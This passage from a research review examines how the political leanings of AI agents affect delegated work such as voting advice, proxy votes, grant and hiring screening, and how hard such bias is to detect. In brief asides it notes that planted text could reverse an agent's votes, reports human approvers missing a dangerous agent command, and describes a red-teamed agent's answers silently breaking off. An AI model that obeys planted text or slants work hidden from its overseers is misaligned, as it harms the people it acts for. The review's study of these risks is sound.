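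A habit of saying yes can't explain the averages either, because they include both wordings of each proposal. But that habit does undermine the results for GPT-4o mini, which, as a trustee, voted to raise tariffs for 97 per cent of the voters and to keep tariffs low for all of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to give reliable scores. Their notation is also inconsistent about which end of the α scale favours the long term, so the exact weights behind the table are uncertain.

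The trustee role also improved some votes, raising Republicans' agreement with the experts from 68 to 87 per cent on the five questions with an expert consensus. But the models' defaults already matched the experts on those questions, so the same movement towards the default produced both the improvement and the bias. Such a trustee helps the voter when the model's default is right, but the voter may be unable to tell when it is.

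This is some of the best evidence that a model's own political leaning can affect a decision it makes for someone, since nobody told the models to be liberal. But it comes from a simulation, so no real Maria could say which vote she would have endorsed, and the delegate's predictions may have relied on party stereotypes. The foundation's instruction to rank applications "by public benefit" is more like an instruction to a trustee than to a delegate, because the agent has to judge what is good rather than predict what the board would choose.

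### Advice on which party to choose

People already ask chatbots how to vote. In January 2026, before a general election in Japan, the Yomiuri newspaper counted 4,700 posts on X asking Grok election questions, according to Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election*.

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of the campaign. All the models had web search switched on. Each profile gave a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and all but the control profiles also stated a left- or right-leaning position on one of 12 issues. The models had to choose one of 11 parties for each profile.

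The voter's stated policy positions affected recommendations far more than anything else in the profile, moving them by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details moved them by 7 at most. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model, although two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on that issue. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in March.

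A model that recommends a left-wing party to a left-wing voter is not leaning left relative to that voter. The models also did not favour the left when the voter gave no opinion. In that case, three of the five recommended the governing Liberal Democrats 41 to 50 per cent of the time, the other two mostly refused to choose, and none recommended the Communists in more than about 7 per cent of cases. Oddly, when several parties fitted a voter's views, the models kept choosing the same one.

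Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources a model can open. Major Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers, while the Communist Party runs a free website with its own newspaper, Akahata, which models often classified as news media. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the largest type of source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's responses. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* reports a similar effect in the Netherlands, where chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones before the March municipal elections, probably because they had less information about the local parties.

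But access to sources can't fully explain the shifts in Japan, because the two versions of Grok relied mostly on national newspapers and still shifted the most towards the Communists. The researchers did not test the effect of allowing or blocking particular sites, and they say that citation patterns do not explain the differences between models. The prompt may be partly responsible. If a voter states only one opinion, the model has no reason to prefer any one of the parties that share it, so it may simply pick the party it has read most about.

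A German study used real voters and found a skew in the other direction. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and gave Gemini 3 Flash their positions on taxes, immigration and climate, with the importance they attached to each. They compared its advice with a simple benchmark, which recommends the party with the smallest value of

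distance = sum over the issues of importance × |voter's position − party's position|

The benchmark was based on where experts had placed the parties on the same scales in 2024. Gemini agreed with it for just under 70 per cent of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of voters, compared with about 20 per cent under the benchmark. About 15 per cent of the sample had voted for the AfD. Gemini recommended the far-left party Die Linke to 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the benchmark.

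Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the benchmark would have sent to the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible causes, including more text about the AfD in the training data and a different theory of how people vote. Suppose a voter places herself at 8 on an immigration scale from 1 to 11, where 11 is the most restrictive. She gives the issue an importance of 5. One party is at 7 and another at 11, so their distances from her, multiplied by importance, are 5 and 15, and the benchmark picks the first. A model that favours the party pushing hardest in her direction would pick the second. Neither method is obviously wrong, and she would not know which one the model had used.

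For just over half the voters, Gemini's choice was closer to their stated views than the party they had voted for, and for about 12 per cent it was further away. The gains were largest among people with little education or little interest in politics. This is a benefit, though the three issues explain only a small part of how people vote. The study also makes it hard to argue that a left-leaning model will always push people left, since most tests put Gemini at or left of the centre.

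### Shareholder votes

Shareholders delegate votes on a much larger scale. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside advisers with Proxy IQ, an AI system that helps vote $7 trillion of clients' shares. Hall built two small versions of such an agent and described them in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*.

The first agent was a personal delegate. Hall worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write down his views on corporate governance, then asked it about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting against the proposal, for reasons he recognised as his own. The second agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, had instructions based on the principles of ISS, one of the two firms that dominate advice to shareholders. With the right prompt, it agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real proposals.

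The 90 per cent agreement with ISS is hard to judge without a baseline. If ISS had opposed 28 of the 35 proposals, an agent that always voted no would have agreed with it 80 per cent of the time. Hall also arrived at the prompt by trying different versions, so the agent might do worse on new proposals. The more useful finding is that emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability" noticeably changed the rate of agreement, so whoever writes the prompt makes some of the political choices. Text planted in a proposal could also reverse the agents' votes.

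Hall supplied the principles for both agents, so their results don't measure a model's default lean. They show that an agent can do fairly well at following the values of the person it acts for once someone has written them down, at least on familiar kinds of proposal.

### Positions that harden

A model can often avoid taking sides in conversation, but not when it acts as an agent that has to cast a vote. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) examined situations between these two by putting eight models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.1, through 20 four-stage role-play scenarios.

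In one scenario, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and the model first has to describe its thoughts and feelings. A privacy group then asks it to sue, and it has to decide whether safety or privacy matters more. Crime falls, but the model's character gets a warning for a minor infraction, and the model has to identify what is non-negotiable. Finally, the police wrongly flag the character as a suspect, and the model has to explain what it is sacrificing and why. Three models graded each response for commitment, from 0 for a refusal or no stance to 5 for a strong stance with a promise to act. Two of the graders, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.1, were also among the eight models tested.

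In the paper's results, average commitment was 3.08 when the models answered a direct political question and 4.47 across the role-play stages, a difference of about 1.4 points. Commitment peaked at 4.75 in the third stage. The abstract instead describes the 1.4 points as a rise from the first stage to the decision.

Some of the increase comes from the questions, since a prompt that asks for non-negotiables and a course of action will get firmer answers than one that asks for views on public cameras. The models became more definite under pressure, but their average position hardly changed. It moved by 0.61 points between the first and fourth stages, on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

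Seven of the eight models had average scores between 25 and 39 points left of zero, and Grok's average was slightly right of zero but not reliably so. These scores overstate the lean, because the same graders scored a deliberately balanced response 15.5 points left of zero. Relative to that response, the seven models were about 9 to 23 points to the left.

A model's average score did not always predict its position on a particular issue. Claude, which scored 25, opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood, while GPT supported both. All eight models would have let a speaker with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. The models were also playing characters with their own interests rather than deciding on behalf of a principal.

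### The weights behind a policy score

A more direct way to study a decision is to vary its consequences and see which ones affect the model's choice. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) is the source of the often repeated finding that AI models penalise unemployment more than anything else when they judge economic policy.

Chupilkin had GPT-4o mini play a minister or central banker and score proposals from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). Each of the five kinds of proposal, such as a fiscal stimulus or a tax reform, came with seven forecasts that could be high or low, giving 5 × 2⁷ = 640 combinations. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times, for 64,000 scores, and used a regression to estimate how much each forecast changed the score.

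| Forecast | Change in score when high instead of low |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Income inequality | −14.3 |
| Risk of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Public debt | −9.0 |
| Inflation | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | +2.9 |

Four other models scored the stimulus package, and unemployment was the largest factor for all of them. Its effect on the score ranged from −12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

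Chupilkin calls this a left-of-centre pattern. The weight on inequality and the environment supports that description, but the ranking depends on how large a change each forecast described. Both growth forecasts were positive, with a rise of either 2 points or half a point, while the inequality forecasts ranged from a clear improvement to a clear deterioration. If the low-growth forecast had been a recession, growth would probably have mattered much more. Avoiding a banking crisis also isn't an especially left-wing priority, and no economists or voters scored the same proposals for comparison.

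The experiment measured priorities, and calling them a political leaning requires a further argument. Knowing the priorities may be more useful to a principal than knowing the leaning. For example, a finance ministry that worries mainly about debt could see from these numbers that GPT-4o mini would approve packages its own staff would reject.

### Choosing between people

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, applied a similar method to immigration, where they could compare the models' choices with people's. In an earlier survey, Americans played immigration officers and chose between pairs of invented applicants. Mao and Zhao gave 10,000 such pairs to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, varying nine attributes that included education, profession, country of origin and plans for work.

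Each attribute has an estimated coefficient, b. If two applicants differ only in that attribute, the odds of choosing the one who has it are e^b to 1. A contract with an American employer, compared with a plan to look for work, had a coefficient of 0.61 for people and 4.39 for GPT-4. That makes the odds about 1.8 to 1 for people and 81 to 1 for GPT-4, so people would choose the applicant with the contract 65 per cent of the time and GPT-4 would 99 per cent of the time. Between a doctor and a janitor, people would choose the doctor 68 per cent of the time and GPT-4 would 94 per cent of the time.

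GPT-4's choices do not consistently match one side of American politics. It almost always rejected people who had once entered the country illegally, and was much stricter about this than the survey respondents. But it chose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the respondents. Its strong preference for professionals could appeal to a business lobby of either party.

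The comparison also makes GPT-4 look more extreme than any one person might be. The human figures combine many respondents, whose different priorities partly cancel out, while GPT-4's figures come from one model applying much the same priorities 10,000 times.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), a study about need, is the closest to the foundation's problem. It had five models act as a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. Both people had the same academic rank, but one came from a country in the Global North and the other from a country in the Global South. The study used 307,200 prompts, covering 2,560 pairs of countries in both orders.

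The three large models usually favoured the requester from the Global South. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 87 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80 per cent and GPT-4o 75 per cent. Two small models usually favoured the northern requester. Llama 3.1 8B chose the requester from the Global South 30 per cent of the time, and a small Gemma model 15 per cent. The order of the options also strongly affected the small models' choices. When the northern requester came first, Llama chose that requester 95 per cent of the time.

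National income explained most of the preference that the large models showed for people from the Global South. They strongly favoured people from poor countries, but when the two countries were equally rich, their preference for the Global South was weak or absent. In a separate test of academic rank, most models favoured doctoral candidates over undergraduates, postdoctoral researchers and professors. GPT-4o did so in all but one of 1,568 decisions.

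In a pilot, the models received one request at a time and approved every one, regardless of country. The preference appeared only when the resource was scarce. Even then, Claude sometimes refused to choose, usually answering "Neither" on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discrimination.

Many conservatives would also prefer the needier of two equal candidates, which is different from putting need above merit. But this preference suggests that if the board didn't specify weights, a large model might give the night shelter and the legal advice project an advantage in any close decision about the foundation's last two places.

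Models can also favour attitudes unrelated to party. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the opening paragraph of 566 real résumés in four ways: the applicant trusted AI, used it without comment, stressed human checks on it, or did not mention it. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé.

All seven models marked down the applicant who was sceptical of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the neutral version to the sceptical one about 86 per cent of the time, although the sceptical paragraph was professional and only emphasised verification and accountability. The models did not consistently favour applicants who trusted AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the trusting and neutral versions about equally often, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the trusting version only about a third of the time. When different candidates competed, the effect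 was small compared with that of real differences in qualifications, so, as with need, it matters mostly between applicants who are otherwise close.

### The same text under another party's name

None of these selection studies varied an applicant's politics. The clearest test of political favouritism would be to submit the same application twice, once as a Democrat's and once as a Republican's. The closest experiments attach a party's name to a text instead of a person. Chen and colleagues did this with parliamentary motions and found that models supported the same motion less often when it was attributed to a right-wing conservative or far-right party.

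Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) ran a similar test with a labelling task in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama models label 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The models saw every statement both without a party name and under the name of each of four parties, from the Greens to the far-right FPÖ.

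The Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the FPÖ's name raised the chance of a "negative" one by 17.2. All four party names affected the models' labels, whereas human coders in an earlier version of the experiment had reacted to the Greens and the FPÖ but not to the two centre parties.

The models treated the party as a clue to a statement's meaning, which need not be prejudice. One statement promises a "modern and objective immigration policy", and the Greens and the FPÖ would probably mean different things by that. But using the party as a clue distorts the results if a researcher wants to know what the words alone convey. The experiment doesn't show that the models favoured either side. Neither it nor the parliamentary study can establish whether a model would mark down a conservative student's essay, remove a socialist's post more readily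 or summarise one party's arguments less fairly. Those tasks need their own tests, in which the party gives the model no useful information about the work.

### One question about 1,162 grants

The American Historical Association was one of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit over the cancelled US humanities grants. Its *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* lists the court exhibits, which show that ChatGPT had little information with which to judge the grants. Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member, submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI. Each answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and fit within 120 characters.

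The words "at all" in that prompt set a very low bar, so a history project that mentions a minority could get a yes. Because the answer must be yes or no, the model can't say that the description is unclear. The 120-character limit leaves hardly any room for an argument beyond the label. DOGE's staff acknowledged that they had not looked at any applications or supporting material, according to CBS News, and they used ChatGPT to help produce reasons for the terminations.

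Besides the model, Fox used another filter, a "Detection List" of keywords, including "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", that he compiled to find what he called the "Craziest Grants". The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, but that spreadsheet had only 1,162 descriptions, so at least about 240 of the cancellations can't have come from it. SDNY Blog reports that the court found DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end.

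Judge McMahon therefore ruled on the officials' conduct. She held that they had violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and had no legal authority to cancel the grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. She called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination", according to PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

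Researchers could test how much the model's own judgement mattered by running the spreadsheet's descriptions again with several reasonable definitions of DEI, some narrow and some broad, and counting how many answers changed. The more answers changed, the more decisions the officials had left to ChatGPT by not defining the term. To test for a political lean as well, researchers could ask an equally vague question about a conservative theme, such as whether each project relates at all to patriotism, and check whether the model interprets one term more broadly than the other.

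## Do the people who delegate notice, and what do they lose?

People who notice an agent's political bias can correct for it or stop using the agent, but bias is harder to notice in delegated work than in conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent caps reads its argument and can disagree with it, while someone who asks an agent for a shortlist usually reads only the shortlist.

### Why finished work hides a lean

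*Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), points out that a user may never see the options an agent rejected or how it reasoned. The brief is mainly about commercial conflicts of interest, such as a travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. A political lean is just as hard to see, since the foundation's shortlist doesn't show that the apprenticeships narrowly missed out.

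Reading the rejections might not do much to reveal bias, because each one can be reasonable. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes models that add caveats to one side's ideas or examine them more sceptically. Any single caveat is defensible, and the bias shows only across many responses. Likewise, the weights behind any single rejection are defensible, and bias in them shows only across many decisions.

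People also learn little from the result about what caused it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback only on its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because many different internal faults can produce the same output and the feedback could not identify the right one. Similarly, a rejection alone doesn't show whether a grant application lost because of the weight the agent put on need, because the agent discounted the applicant's evidence, or because the application had a real flaw. Programmers at least find out that their program doesn't work, but people can use a slanted shortlist without noticing anything wrong.

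### How many cases it takes

Some invented numbers show how hard a small lean is to detect. Suppose an agent screens applications to a grant scheme and accepts 50 per cent of those from secular charities but only 47 per cent of equally good ones from churches. The number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. The squared term is about 7.85, so

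n = 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2491) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

The scheme therefore needs about 8,700 decisions in total. A funder that receives 200 applications a year, half from each group, would need more than 43 years to reach that number. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 385 cases per group, and a 1-point gap about 39,200.

If a manager checks 50 decisions, 25 from each group, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two acceptance rates by about 14 points, far more than a 3-point gap. The check would give a statistically significant result about 5.5 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if the agent had no lean. In roughly 36 per cent of such checks, the churches would have the higher acceptance rate. The gap would have to be about 35 points, such as 50 per cent against 15, for the manager to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

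Real principals are usually worse off than this manager, because the example assumes that someone knows which groups to compare and that the groups' applications are equally good. If the churches' applications are slightly weaker on average, a 3-point gap may be fair. If the manager doesn't know which groups to compare and tries 20 unrelated ways of grouping the applicants, at least one will probably show a statistically significant gap by chance.

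A gap this small can still affect many people. If 10,000 churches apply over the years, the lean costs them about 300 grants.

### Do people notice a slanted assistant?

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest political experiment. The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used hidden instructions to create the slant and did not mention bias beforehand. Participants completed two tasks, exchanging three to 20 messages with the model in each.

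In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the model about them. One topic was something that usually appeals to conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other was something that usually appeals to liberals, such as multifamily housing.

On the conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative model had 2.7 times the odds of a larger rightward shift compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. The conservative model had no detectable effect on Republicans, probably because they already agreed with it. The liberal model moved both parties left. On the liberal topics, the conservative model roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger rightward shift in both parties. The liberal model didn't move people further left on these topics, because the neutral model had already moved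 them left.

The other task was closer to delegated work. Participants acted as a mayor who divides money among four services. They discussed their plan with the model and then submitted a final version. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model was biased against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
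|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Of the participants who used a biased model, 54 per cent said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. This is weak evidence that they could recognise bias, because Fisher and colleagues do not report how often users of the neutral model said the same. Participants who noticed the bias seemed to be influenced about as much as those who didn't, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

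Knowing about AI may have protected participants a little. Among Democrats discussing the conservative topics, those who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by the slant. In the budget task, the only signs of protection were marginal and limited to one service in each party. Participants rated their own knowledge and the researchers ran many comparisons, so these results merit further research but are too weak to justify relying on user training.

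All three versions of the model used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, so a user who looks for a pushy tone would find little difference between them. The versions differed in which considerations they raised. For example, the conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one talked about equity and vulnerable residents.

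The study has two main limits as evidence about delegation. The researchers biased the models on purpose, so the effects may be larger than those of a default lean. The participants also made the final decision themselves instead of leaving it to a model.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about social issues while a biased model suggested how to complete their text. Their writing and their answers to a later survey both moved towards the model's position, and most of them did not realise it. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning participants before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this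 happens because people come to see the view as something they wrote themselves.

### People who review recommendations

Employers often rely on human review to catch an AI system's mistakes. In one survey, 80 per cent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well such review works when the AI's recommendations favour one race in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025).

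In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified candidates had similarly strong work histories. They simulated the recommendations and based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked résumés. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 rounds. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

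| Recommendations | Share that favoured white candidates | Chance that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Never favoured white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, concludes that people accept an AI system's bias unless it is obvious. But the table suggests that people often accept obvious bias too, because most participants also followed recommendations that favoured only one race. Even those who rated the advice as poor often moved towards it.

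However, the four main candidates were about equally good, so following the advice did not lead participants to choose weaker ones. People might resist more if a bias led them to choose someone clearly worse. The choice for the foundation's last two places is similarly close. Political slant may also be harder to spot than racial bias, because applicants rarely state their politics, while these résumés listed racial and ethnic organisations.

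*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a related problem with questions that have right answers, which is that a model's suggestions helped people less when the model was wrong. People answered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

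### People who approve an agent's actions

People who review an agent's work have more to read and more to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who supervised a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent blocked it. About 17 per cent blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

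Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. But the fall over a session matches what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls approval fatigue, in which users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. The paper also describes an older problem known as the irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails.

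A dangerous command is a single, visible mistake, and people agree on the right response to it. A reviewer who misses one is unlikely to notice that an agent prefers one kind of charity by three points. Even statisticians with time to read carefully approved most of the slanted analyses that Miao and colleagues showed them.

People seem to examine some kinds of request more closely than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to take an action but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. Users can reject a plan for many reasons besides bias, but a board might similarly pay more attention to a proposed set of weights than to 200 separate scores.

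Reviewers' own judgement may also change over time. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the system disagreed and in almost none where it agreed. The study found that this interaction made people's judgements more biased.

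If something similar happens with values, agency loss becomes harder to measure. The board would originally have given merit 70 per cent of the weight, so the agency loss from the agent's two picks was 2.5 points. After several years of reading the agent's shortlists, the board might give need and merit equal weight. The legal advice project, the night shelter and the apprenticeships would then score 7 each, and no pair would score higher than the agent's. The agency loss would be zero, although the agent had not changed. The board might have learned something about need, or it might have become used to the agent's preferences, but the agency loss would be the same in both cases.

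### A task that stopped without explanation

A provider's influence can also interrupt a task. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run programs. One agent, Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model made and hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A researcher asked Quinn about a news story on Jimmy Lai, the Hong Kong media owner and British citizen whom a court had just sentenced to 20 years in prison. Quinn searched the web and gathered the main facts, including the charges and the foreign condemnation. Its reply then broke off mid-sentence with the message "An unknown error occurred". The same thing happened when the researcher asked about a study of censorship in Chinese models. When the researcher asked for help finding the cause, Quinn started describing the study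 and broke off again.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures to interference by the provider. That is plausible, but the case doesn't prove it. The agents often malfunctioned for ordinary reasons, and the paper reports no comparable set of non-political questions. Both replies about the censorship study also stopped near a marker that some models use to separate reasoning from answers, and the marker might have caused a technical fault. The reply about Lai contained no such marker, so it is better evidence of a political filter.

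The missing explanation is a problem for the person who delegated the task, whatever the cause. The researcher noticed because they were watching when the conversation stopped. If a company used the agent to summarise 60 news stories overnight and told it to skip any that failed, the morning briefing might contain 58 summaries. Readers would see no slant in them and might not know that two stories about Hong Kong were missing.

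### Who bears the loss

The principal gets an outcome it would not have chosen, though the foundation's loss may be small. If the other 18 projects average 8 points each on the board's scale, the best possible shortlist is worth 159.3 points, and losing 2.5 points reduces its value by less than 2 per cent. But the apprenticeship scheme and the parenting classes each lose their whole grant.

Those applicants did not choose the agent, and they know even less about it than the board does. They can also be harmed when the board is not. Even if the board shares the agent's preference for need, an applicant who relied on a published promise to weigh both criteria equally has a fair complaint.

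Some people who delegate may prefer not to know how an agent gets its results. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate tasks in which cheating earned them more money. People asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a broad goal or train it on examples than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. The experiments were about dishonesty rather than politics, but a vague instruction such as "find the right sort of applicant" could also let someone avoid knowing how the agent chooses.

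People who delegate decisions to a model may also be legally liable for the results. In the case over the cancelled humanities grants, the court held the US government responsible for how it used ChatGPT's answers. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of models' leanings on workplace questions, notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems for recruiting and evaluating job applicants as high-risk. A grant-maker whose agent disfavoured churches might face a claim of religious discrimination even if nobody had intended to discriminate.

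A successful claim may still be unlikely. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits cannot hold the makers of disloyal agents to account, because users can't see the breach and each usually loses little. A rejected applicant who suspects a political lean would have the same difficulty, and would need the decisions about thousands of other applicants to prove a 3-point gap.

### The same error in many places

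If many principals use the same model, their errors no longer cancel out. Suppose 100 funders each delegate to someone with a political lean. The leans vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The standard deviation of the average lean is

10 × √[(1 + 99ρ) / 100]

If the funders' leans are independent (ρ = 0), their average typically strays 1 point from zero. If every funder uses the same model in the same way (ρ = 1), it typically strays 10 points. With a correlation of 0.3 it strays 5.5 points, so moderately similar models remove more than half the benefit of having many decision-makers.

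*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing a different supplier from everyone else may protect people less than it seems to.

Applicants would notice the effect as repeated rejection. If five funders each reject half of all applicants independently, about 3 per cent of applicants are rejected by all five, but if the funders all use one model with the same criteria, 50 per cent are. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that correlated biases in language models also cause some groups to be excluded from hiring more often than others.

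Evidence from real hiring is more reassuring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applications to employers that used pymetrics, a system that scores candidates on short games. It found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one scoring model, but very few applicants had applied to two employers that used the same model. These scoring models were not language models, however, and the overlap could be much greater if most employers relied on a few general-purpose models.

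Shared leans can also affect what people appear to think. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had language models improve people's social media posts about disputed subjects. Gemma 3 12B rewrote posts on each topic tested, including 400 on feminism. It shifted the opinions expressed on every topic, making them more favourable to the subject on all but atheism. Most of the other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, showed similar patterns.

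Nobody had assigned these models a political belief, so the study is some of the better evidence that default leanings can change delegated work. The opinions the models gave when asked directly did not reliably match their edits to the posts. Each user would see only a slight change to their own post, but together these changes would shift public opinion as it appears to readers of the whole discussion.

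One advantage of a shared lean is that evidence of it accumulates faster. Forty-four funders with 200 decisions each have 8,800 between them, enough to detect the 3-point gap in a year. But none of them could detect it alone, so someone would have to combine their records.

### When delegation is worth the risk

People who delegate don't need a perfectly aligned agent. For example, they hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) formalises this trade-off. In its model, the value of delegating depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it can access.

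They first ask when a principal should trust an agent with any decision at all. Let A be a set of options, B(A) the option the agent would choose from it, and u the principal's utility. Universal delegation requires that, for every set A and every option a in it,

E[u(B(A))] ≥ E[u(a)]

where E is the average according to the principal's own beliefs. In words, the principal must never expect to do better by choosing an option herself.

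This condition is very strict. Under some technical assumptions, Herrmann and colleagues prove that it holds only if the agent shares every preference the principal would have once she knew exactly what the agent believed and valued. The reason is that "any decision" includes decisions built around a disagreement. If the agent would pick the night shelter where a fully informed board would pick the apprenticeships, delegation does worse on at least one decision. The agent's skill at other tasks cannot make up for this, because the condition applies to each decision separately.

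Trusting an agent with one kind of task requires much less, because gains on some cases can outweigh losses on others. Suppose the board loses 2.5 points on the shortlist because the agent prefers need, but would lose 4 points through mistakes if its tired members read 200 applications in a weekend. The board gains 1.5 points by delegating, even though the agent reverses the board's weights. Now suppose the agent also divides the foundation's whole budget between emergency relief and training, where the same disagreement leads to a 20-point loss. The board should delegate the shortlist and keep the budget, since delegating both would bring the 20-point loss along with the 1.5-point gain.

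Extra knowledge doesn't always outweigh misalignment. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob knows one value that the box does not contain, but he is equally likely to value every payoff 4 higher or 3 lower than she does. If he decides for her, she gets about 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision.

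What people lose by delegating can also depend on how much more the agent can do than they can. An agent that reads applications in 12 languages may find better projects than a board that reads two, even if its ranking matches the board's preferences less closely. But an agent's greater reach can also leave people worse off, for example if it makes expensive commitments that a slower human would never have had time to make.

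In another example, the paper's scoring rule for these comparisons favors Alice paying Bob to decide for her, although she would lose about $2 on average by doing so and nothing by never opening the box. The rule credits Bob for refusing gambles that his own fee has made worse. Comparing the principal's average payoff with and without delegation avoids this problem.

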